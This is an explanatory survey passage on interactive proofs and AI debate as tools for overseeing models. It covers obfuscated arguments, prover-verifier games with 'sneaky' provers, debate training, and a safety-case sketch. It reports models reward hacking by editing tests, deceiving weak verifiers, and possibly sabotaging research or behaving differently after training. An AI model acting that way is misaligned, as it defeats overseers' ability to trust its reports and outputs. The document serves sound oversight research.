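Robustness is a better fit for conclusions that rest on many judgments, such as whether most reviewers would approve a report. But a vote of 51% to 49% is robust to changes in only about 1% of the answers, and the verifier does not know in advance how close the vote is. If the verifier assumes more robustness than there is, it takes too few samples and cannot detect the mistake from the exchange.

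The condition on memory has little to do with human judgment. A laboratory could meet it for a model that runs on its own isolated machines and only answers questions. It would be much harder to meet for an agent that browses the web and edits files.

All the single-prover protocols also need a program that specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task when the verifier has no such program, such as when people train an AI system to do something they cannot do themselves.

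## What happens when the provers have limited computing power

IP = PSPACE and the theorem about debate both assume the honest party can solve any problem in PSPACE, which no real AI system can do. Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, points out that limits on the honest prover affect only completeness, because soundness has to hold against every prover. Debate needs an honest party for both completeness and soundness, because Bob has to be able to expose Alice's false claims.

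To prove how many assignments satisfy a formula with 100 variables, an honest prover using the sum-check protocol has to add up about 2¹⁰⁰ values in the first round. At a billion values per second, this would take about 40 trillion years, so the verifier would never get a proof, even if the prover already knew the correct total. But a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power would still have almost no chance of convincing the verifier of a false total.

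In a debate by halving, Bob has to know which half of Alice's false total is wrong. If he can't work this out, he has to guess, and the judge will almost certainly accept her total. Alice can win this way without being stronger than Bob, because making up a number takes no computing power.

### Proofs that an efficient prover can give

In *Delegating Computation* (2017, first version 2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum looked for problems that have proofs with a realistic prover, meaning that the honest prover runs in polynomial time, and a verifier whose running time is nearly proportional to the length of the input. Theorists call such proofs doubly efficient. They save the verifier work, since it could solve these problems alone if it had more time. For example, a phone could check a server's computation, or a research project could check results from volunteers' computers. Soundness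 still has to hold against provers with unlimited computing power.

Goldreich describes a simple case involving groups of mutual friends. Suppose a network has 1,024 people, and the prover claims that no five of them are all friends with one another. Any five people form ten pairs. If each pair gets a 1 when the two are friends and a 0 when they are not, the product of the ten numbers is 1 only if all five are friends with one another. The claim is therefore true exactly when the products for all 1,024⁵ choices add up to 0.

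The sum-check protocol can prove this. Each person's number takes 10 bits, so for a group of five the polynomial has 50 variables and the protocol takes 50 rounds. In the last step, the verifier evaluates the polynomial by going through the list of friendships once for each of the ten pairs. A false claim passes with probability below one in a trillion. The honest prover needs on the order of 10¹⁵ steps, about as many as it takes to try every group. For groups of 300 people, the protocol would still be sound, but the same method would take about 1,024³⁰⁰ steps, which is more than any prover could finish.

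Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol covers many more problems. It works on a circuit arranged in layers. The prover states the output, and the two parties use the sum-check protocol to turn a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below. They repeat this until they reach the input, which the verifier can read. The prover's time is polynomial in the number of gates, whereas the verifier's depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers. The verifier therefore saves a great deal of time when a million gates form 50 layers, but none when each gate has to wait for the one before, because there are then a million layers. The verifier also needs a short description of the wiring, because it does not have time to read the whole circuit.

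*Constant Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) gives interactive proofs for long computations that use little memory, and the number of rounds stays fixed as the input grows. In Goldreich's account, the memory has to stay below about the square root of the input's length, which is 1,000 bits for a million-bit input.

Doubly efficient proof systems can cover every problem solvable in polynomial time only if all such problems can also be solved using memory nearly proportional to the length of the input. This is because, as Goldreich shows, a machine with that much memory could search all possible exchanges with the fast verifier. These protocols also use arithmetization, so they do not work in general when the computation consults human judgment.

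### Debates that an efficient debater can win

Doubly efficient debate allows questions to a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and proved that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

Suppose a program takes a million steps, some of which consult the judge, and Alice misstates its output. The debaters apply halving to the states of the program's memory, and Bob can find the false half in each round by running the program himself. After 20 rounds, the verifier checks one step, which requires at most one question to the judge. A program with a billion steps also requires at most one question. Alice's extra computing power does not help her, because every step has one correct result and Bob can compute it.

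In a debate, the verifier's work is roughly proportional to the program's memory. With a single prover, it grows with the square of the memory in the best result that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, and nobody knows whether a single prover can match the debate. If the debaters use cross-examination, the verifier does not have to read the memory states.

Alice may also propose a plan and then argue that it will work. The theorem does not limit how long she takes to find the plan. It requires that a person could, in principle, check her whole argument step by step, and that the debaters can produce this argument and go through it. The debaters must also predict the judge's answers accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that debaters may not be able to do this.

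People do not always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a debate about probabilities. In their example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves out one study because its methods are flawed and says there is a 3/4 probability that a person would agree with this decision. If Bob disputes this probability, the verifier asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

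Small errors in the probabilities can add up. Suppose a program asks 1,000 questions and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. If people always answer yes, the program does too. But if Alice puts each probability at 99.9%, the program outputs yes only 37% of the time, and Bob can point only to an error of 0.1% in any one answer. The theorem therefore requires the output's probability to change by less than K times δ if no answer's probability changes by more than δ. K is about 1,000 for the all-yes program, but 4 is enough for a program that takes the majority of 1,000 answers when each is yes with probability 3/4.

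The number of answers the verifier needs is proportional to K² and does not depend on the program's length. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed probability still takes millions of answers, even when K is 1.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An AI system may reach a conclusion in a few steps that make sense only to it, while an argument a person could check would be far longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, points out that the longer argument can be impossible to write out even if its length is only polynomial in that of the shorter one. If the length is cubed, for example, 10,000 steps become a trillion. The debaters would then have to explore a small part of the argument without writing out the rest, as in the original debate by halving.

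In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can exploit limited computing power. They had people debate physics problems in front of human judges. The dishonest side could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the error. They called these obfuscated arguments.

A debater can use formal logic to hide the flaw in an argument. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and makes two subclaims: that A is true, and that A implies F. If A is true, the second subclaim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first subclaim is false, and the second is true because a false statement implies anything. So exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which. Alice can split both subclaims again in a similar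 way, using new statements. After 20 levels, there are about a million subclaims, and still only one is false. If Bob has to guess, he has about a one in a million chance of finding it.

Numbers that are hard to factor provide another example. Let N be the product of two secret primes with about 300 digits each. A fast test shows that N is not prime, so both debaters know that it has factors, but Alice claims that it has none. She picks a number X and says that N has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is wrong, but he can't tell which without learning something about the factors, and neither debater knows an efficient way to find them. Alice can keep splitting the range, and Bob will have to guess about a thousand times.

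If a single prover used the sum-check protocol to argue falsely that N has no factors, the verifier would almost always catch it, even though neither of them knew the factors. But an honest prover could not use the same protocol to show that a prime of this size has no factors, because the sum would have far too many terms for the prover to compute.

Barnes and Christiano argue that the judge can't simply reject every long argument in which a single error would be fatal, because honest arguments can also take this form. They began to write out honest arguments for two of their physics problems, and each had about 30 parts before it was half finished. To rule for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single part. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument must contain an error somewhere. Checking a step is unlikely to show the judge which argument is honest,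 because almost every step in the dishonest one is also correct.

They doubted that the factoring example would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof. They were more worried about the physics examples. They believed they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

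Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, not everything in PSPACE. MA is a version of NP in which the verifier may toss coins while checking a written proof. So the argument must be short enough for the debaters to write out, or robust enough for random checks to find an error.

### Stating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives Bob an easier task. Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

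Suppose Alice's false claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. In the original debate, Bob would have to pick the false one and would fail nine times out of ten. In the new protocol, he says that each is true with probability 90%. If Alice says that this is too low for one of them, she gains 0.1 when that subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about which subclaim is false.

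Bob also has to say how the subclaims depend on one another. If he treated them as independent, his estimates would imply a 35% chance that all ten are true. That would contradict his estimate that the original claim is almost certainly false, and Alice would earn a reward for exposing the contradiction. He avoids this by saying that exactly one of the ten is false. In the last round, the verifier compares Bob's estimate with a person's judgment.

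A dishonest Bob can use the same method against a true argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each of his estimates is off by only 0.1, but his conclusion about the original claim is completely wrong. Alice is therefore sure to come out ahead only if her argument is ρ-stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever no subclaim's probability is off by more than ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρ × ε. For an argument that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. The possible reward grows by a factor of ρ in each round, so that catching Bob late makes up for what Alice lost earlier.

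If Alice knows her claim is true but has no stable argument for it, the protocol rejects the claim. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because lacking a stable argument does not help a false claim get accepted.

Under the theorem, Bob can compete with Alice using "comparable" computing power, but the factor between their computing power can be enormous. With q subclaims per round, the factor includes 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no practical way to find it, because the procedure that constructs the strategy needs the correct answers at every step. The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

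### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in 2026. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. The parties agree beforehand on how these answers determine the conclusion. If Bob shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few answers, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on it.

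In the earlier example, a claim counts as true if most papers in a field are correct and support it. If the claim is false but Alice counts 66 of 99 papers in its favour, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and the chance that she is wrong about it is at least 17/66, or just over 1/4.

If Alice counts only 50 papers, Bob's chance may be as low as 1 in 50. With 50,000 papers out of 99,999, it may be 1 in 50,000. Under the new protocol, Bob can object to such a close count, and Alice loses even if the count is correct. She would have to find a different argument for her claim.

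Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob gives each of Alice's answers a weight of zero or more. Whenever reversing a set of answers would change the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. Bob chooses weights with the smallest possible total, which is ρ. He then draws a subclaim with probability proportional to the weight of its answer. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing her wrong answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob draws a subclaim she answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ.

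| Rule for the conclusion | Alice's answers | ρ | Bob's chance of drawing a wrong answer, if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 subclaims are true | 66 true | 66/17, or about 3.9 | At least 26% |
| Most of 99 subclaims are true | 50 true | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 subclaims are true | 99 true | 99 | At least 1% |
| At least one of 99 subclaims is true | 1 true | 1 | 100% |

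A subclaim may be too complicated for a person to judge, so Alice may have to break it up again. If there are d levels, Bob has to draw a wrong answer at each of them to reach an error, and his chance of doing so is ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that chance is 1/1,024, and about 4,700 debates give a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once. A person has to judge a subclaim at the end of each debate that gets that far. This is a lot of work, but much less than checking the full argument, which has about 9.5 billion subclaims at the bottom if each claim is split into 99. This advantage disappears when the conclusion at each level requires every subclaim to be true, because ρ is then 99.

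An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim she introduces. The theorem also assumes that the judge's answers are correct. If Alice has to win thousands of debates in a row, one mistake by the judge could make her lose even though her claim is true.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgments. Suppose an argument has d levels, every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and every question at the bottom is different. If a checker asks m questions, there is some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion but that it looks at with probability at most m/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, 99% reliability requires roughly 1,000 questions, including those Bob asks or answers for himself by predicting the judge. Doubly efficient debate needs only one answer from the judge, but Bob has to go through the whole argument.

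The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker. In the protocol, Bob only calculates weights and draws at random, so he does not need to be a powerful AI system. A verifier that could do these calculations could replace him, which would turn the debate into a single-prover proof. The condition on the argument is also close to the one for a single prover, since ρ is at most about 1/ε if the conclusion still holds after changes to any fraction ε of the answers. Debate therefore loses much of its advantage over a single prover when Bob cannot find errors. It keeps some flexibility because Alice can choose how to break up a claim during the debate, whereas the single-prover protocols for robust computations need a complete program at the start.

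### What each debater can count on

Li and colleagues say that honesty is a dominant strategy in their protocol, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. This assumes that a suitable argument exists and that the debate is repeated often enough. Bob's rule for drawing subclaims depends only on Alice's answers and how they combine, so he can use the same rule against every Alice.

Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, based on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy and Bob, the follower, chooses the best reply to it. Bob's estimates have to be good enough that Alice cannot find fault with them using that strategy, and the proof constructs them by querying her strategy many times. If training changes how Alice argues, Bob may need new estimates. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable with dominant strategies, but they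 do not prove this.

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over a collection of questions, whereas the protocol of Li and colleagues gives Bob a chance of at least ρ⁻ᵈ of exposing a false answer to any individual question. In prover-estimator debate, Alice's average reward may hardly fall if she answers 999 out of 1,000 questions correctly and lies about the last, even if that question is the most important one.

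Neither protocol helps with a true conclusion if every argument the debaters can find for it needs all of its many steps to be correct, as a long mathematical proof does. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and using debate only for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

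## Training and testing AI models as provers and debaters

The theorems about debate concern what a good strategy can achieve. Developers train a neural network to debate instead of writing its strategy by hand, so they then have to find out what it has learned. How much this matters depends on whether anyone still checks the model's answers once it is in use.

### Checking an answer or shaping the model

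In an interactive proof, the verifier accepts or rejects a particular answer when someone needs it. Soundness holds regardless of how the developers built the prover.

Debate began mainly as a proposal for training. Two copies of a model debate many questions, a judge picks the winner of each debate, and training makes the winner's behaviour more likely. After that, Irving and colleagues note, users can take a model's opening answer and skip the debate. Similarly, training a system that acts, such as a robot, would need one debate per action, but the trained system would act without debating. To save human time, Irving and colleagues would also train another model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates.

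Suppose training produces a model that answers 99% of questions correctly. A user who asks one question cannot tell whether the answer is among the 1% that are wrong. A verifier using a sound interactive proof would catch almost every wrong answer, even from a model that was wrong half the time. But it would leave the user without an answer whenever the model was right but could not prove it.

Developers can also combine the two uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, want Bob to keep looking for flaws after training. But researchers often use a verifier only to train a prover. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), this has been the main role of games between provers and verifiers in machine learning.

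### Verifiers that learn what to accept

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks together, a prover and a verifier. Training rewarded the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answered yes, even if that answer was wrong. The prover was therefore rewarded for helping the verifier when the claim was true and for deceiving it when the claim was false.

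Whether such a game leads to honest checking depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in its messages, so the prover does best by sending uninformative ones. If the verifier already knows the question when it chooses its rule, it can choose "always give this answer" and never learn to check anything. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to a rule before seeing the question and the prover then responds, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The definition of soundness follows the same order, since the verifier is fixed first and must then withstand every prover.

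In one experiment, each image was a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares with a single plus sign. The verifier had to determine the colour of the plus but could look at only part of the image, and the prover could suggest where to look. The verifier learned to look there and judge for itself. When the prover's claim about the colour was false, the prover pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier rejected.

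Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and tested it against a prover they had trained further and against messages that an optimisation program had searched for to make it accept false claims. The verifier's specificity, the share of false claims it rejected, was 1.0 against the stronger prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had never faced a deceptive one in training, and its specificity was 0. The paper calls this score specificity in some places and precision in others, but it cannot be precision, because the second verifier still accepted every true claim and so its precision was above 0.

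These attacks test soundness but do not prove it. Anil and colleagues point out that there may still be hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea at OpenAI to large language models solving grade-school math problems. They first trained a model only to reach correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

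The researchers then trained a prover for two roles. They rewarded it for convincing a much smaller verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. After each round, they retrained the verifier on solutions from all the provers so far, and it became harder to fool. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. With a thousandth, some attacks kept succeeding until the fifth round.

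People also found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check as training went on. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct, but they were less often correct than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

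Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and the verifier stopped becoming more robust when the two had equal power. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

The researchers required only that their verifier rarely accept a false solution from provers of the same family that had trained against it for a limited time. This is a much weaker requirement than soundness in complexity theory, since a more capable model, or one that trained for longer, might still fool the verifier. The method also needs problems with known answers to determine which role a solution fits.

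*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and a separate translator rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. The solver does not change, so its accuracy does not fall. The solutions were clearer in the experiments, but no one has yet run a large-scale test with human readers.

### Provers that answer questions

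In the games described so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, so they resemble NP proofs. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. They prove that equilibria of their game correspond to valid interactive proofs, but only if the players are concerned with the verifier's worst-case error. Standard training methods reduce the average error instead.

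The first experiment used the graph isomorphism problem. The graphs had about ten points each, and the verifier was too weak to solve the problem alone. When it could question one prover, it learned to recognise isomorphic pairs almost perfectly. One simple strategy available to it was to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. The verifier did not improve with two debaters, or with two provers on the same side.

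In theory, two debaters can settle this problem in one move, but the networks in the experiment failed to learn a working debate. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the difference mainly to the task, which suits a verifier that asks questions, so the result does not show that debate is generally harder to learn.

The second experiment was closer to practical use. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its description, with help from one or more copies of the stronger GPT-4o. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Under every protocol, the verifier did better than one that had trained alone. The improvement was largest, around 11%, when the verifier questioned a single prover or two provers on the same side.

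Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. This count is closer to what soundness requires than average accuracy is. The protocol with two provers on the same side did best on this measure. Changing the training method improved this score for every protocol, especially debate. It also made the verifier that worked alone much more accurate, so part of the protocols' original advantage probably came from how the researchers had trained that baseline.

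Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods do not guarantee safety. The theorems about proofs do not apply to a verifier that has learned its rule from examples. Training also rewards the prover for misleading the verifier when that serves the prover's goal, which could produce models that are good at manipulating people.

### Models that prove their answers to a fixed verifier

A verifier written by hand can keep the full soundness guarantee. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and then convinces such a verifier. The verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability on every input and against every prover, whereas the model's success rate is an average over inputs.

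They trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18. The model proves this by giving two whole numbers, 4 and −5, for which

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The verifier checks this equation and that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left side, so none can be larger than 18. If the model claimed 9 instead, no whole numbers would satisfy the corresponding equation, because any sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the model writes.

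| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The first model is right most often, but its user has to trust every answer equally. The last model proves 96% of its answers, and those are certain to be correct. More than half of the remaining 4% are also correct, but the user cannot tell which. The second model leaves nearly 40% of its answers unproved even though almost all of them are right, which illustrates why a failed proof is poor evidence that a claim is false.

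The models did much better with intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding greatest common divisors by repeated division. They could also prove answers that needed more steps than their training examples showed, so they had not simply learned to copy out the method. Rewarding the models for accepted proofs worked without further examples but took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for learning from examples.

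The experiment is a modest test of interactive proofs, because the verifier sends the prover no questions and greatest common divisors are easy to compute. Amit and colleagues also had to train the model for this one task, and a new task would need its own verifier. Their reward method has since become widely used as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's output during training. But if developers run the check only in training, users have no guarantee that an individual answer is correct.

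### Machine-checked proofs

Models that write formal proofs also fit the definition of self-proving models, as Amit and colleagues point out. One example is AlphaGeometry, which can prove olympiad-level geometry theorems. Other models write proofs in languages such as Lean.

A proof checker checks the logic of each proof, so users don't need to trust the model. They do need to trust the checker and the formal statement of what the model proved. If the proof is about software, for example, someone still has to judge, without a formal proof, whether the statement covers what users need.

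These are written proofs, which need neither random questions nor an opponent. They are hard to find but short enough for a computer to check. Where a formal statement exists and a model can find such a proof, a protocol that covers all of PSPACE is unnecessary.

### Debate before a weak classifier

Irving and colleagues reported the first debate experiment in their original proposal, using MNIST digits and a judge that saw only a few pixels of each image. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. Neither could lie about a pixel, but each could choose pixels that would mislead the judge.

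| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar must name its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures show how often the judge chose the correct digit. Requiring the liar to commit to one false digit made the judge much more accurate, because all the liar's pixels then had to fit that digit. Commitment plays a similar role in the sum-check protocol.

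Many of the lies that still succeeded involved an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest debater could not show that a stroke was missing. This made it hard to convince the judge that a 5 was not an 8.

The debaters in this experiment chose their moves by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, trying 10,000 continuations before each move. They were not trained, so the experiment tests whether the honest debater wins when both sides play well, but not whether training would produce such play. Random pixels are also a weak comparison, since a single honest helper could have chosen better ones.

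### A single adviser is not an interactive proof

Later experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. The researchers assign the answer, which is wrong about half the time. Consultancy pairs a strong party with a weak one, but it is not an interactive proof because it has no rules that make a false claim fail. The judge chooses the questions freely, and a persuasive consultant can have a good reply to every one. In the sum-check protocol, by contrast, a false claim almost always leads to another false claim, until the verifier reaches one it can check itself. An experiment in which debate beats consultancy therefore provides no evidence about how debate compares with a single-prover proof.

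*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested judges on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. With debate, model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. This gave the judge some reliable evidence, much as the true pixels did in the MNIST game.

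Debate helps less when the debaters are more capable than the judge but have no hidden text. Kenton and colleagues studied this case in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary, debate beat consultancy but improved only a little on a judge that answered alone. Elasky and colleagues' 2026 results suggest a reason, because they found that without training, debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

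Human judges may benefit more from debate than model judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people. The participants chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

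| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The people who read debates improved by 16 percentage points, while those who questioned an adviser did not improve. However, the debate group started about ten points lower, so the gap of about nine points between the final scores is a more cautious estimate of debate's advantage. Even after a debate, individual judges were wrong in more than 40% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

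Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related topic that the debate had not covered. The judges' accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise provides no statistical evidence of transfer. When model judges of the same kind discussed the debate as a group, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

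### Training models by debate

None of these results shows what happens when a model learns from the judge's verdicts. Even if the judge is usually right, training on its verdicts can go badly, because it rewards the model for finding the cases in which the judge is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking. Li and colleagues mention software tasks in which models learned to edit the tests so that their code always passed. In some cases, the models then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to programming.

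Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human judge. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that did not change during training.

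Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If the judge votes for Alice six times, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. One model plays both parts, with different instructions for each. In the comparison, the judge sees Alice's solution without Bob's criticism. The researchers know the correct answers but use them only to measure the results.

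Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her solutions got worse, because she was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed there through many more training steps. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

The stability matters more than the two extra points because developers would use debate on questions whose correct answers they do not know. They could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so they would not know when to stop.

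The debate worked only after the researchers restricted Bob. In early trials, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting him to at most 150 words fixed this but also prevented him from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, Alice's accuracy improved, but Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms.

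Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge. The model exploited this judge sooner, but letting Alice reply to Bob made up for this. When they instructed the model to behave badly, training still improved its accuracy, and debate did better than the comparison.

These debates are much shorter than the ones in the PSPACE theorem. They have two moves, a solution and a criticism, which in theory reach only the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Li and colleagues report that large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has already relied on a longer exchange, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

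The 74.7% accuracy is for Alice's answers alone, which are all users would get if they skipped the debate after training. About a quarter were wrong, and the training did not identify which ones.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The case rests on four claims, and theorems about debate support only part of the second.

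1. **The agent has become good at the debate game.** The theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but training has to find it. Training can reinforce only behaviour that the model tries, so Buhl and colleagues require some assurance that it explores enough strategies. An agent that deliberately avoided honest play could keep training from rewarding it.
2. **Good play implies that the agent is mostly honest.** This needs a protocol in which honesty wins with realistic computing power and a judge whose mistakes the debaters cannot exploit. The dispute over whether one debater will be truthful bears on this claim, as do the word limits in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.
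3. **The agent does not become much less honest in use.** New tasks may differ from those in training, and an agent could behave differently once it recognises that training is over. Buhl and colleagues propose to continue the training during use, which means that some debates have to continue too.
4. **The setting can tolerate some errors.** Training that makes an agent honest on average leaves some answers wrong.

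The second claim also requires debaters that really compete, even when one model plays both parts, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

The fourth claim requires more for some tasks than for others. An agent that runs 1,000 experiments and reports ten of them falsely has an honesty rate of 99%. A company may lose little from this if it repeats the important experiments, but 99% is not enough if one of the ten false reports decides whether the company releases a dangerous system.
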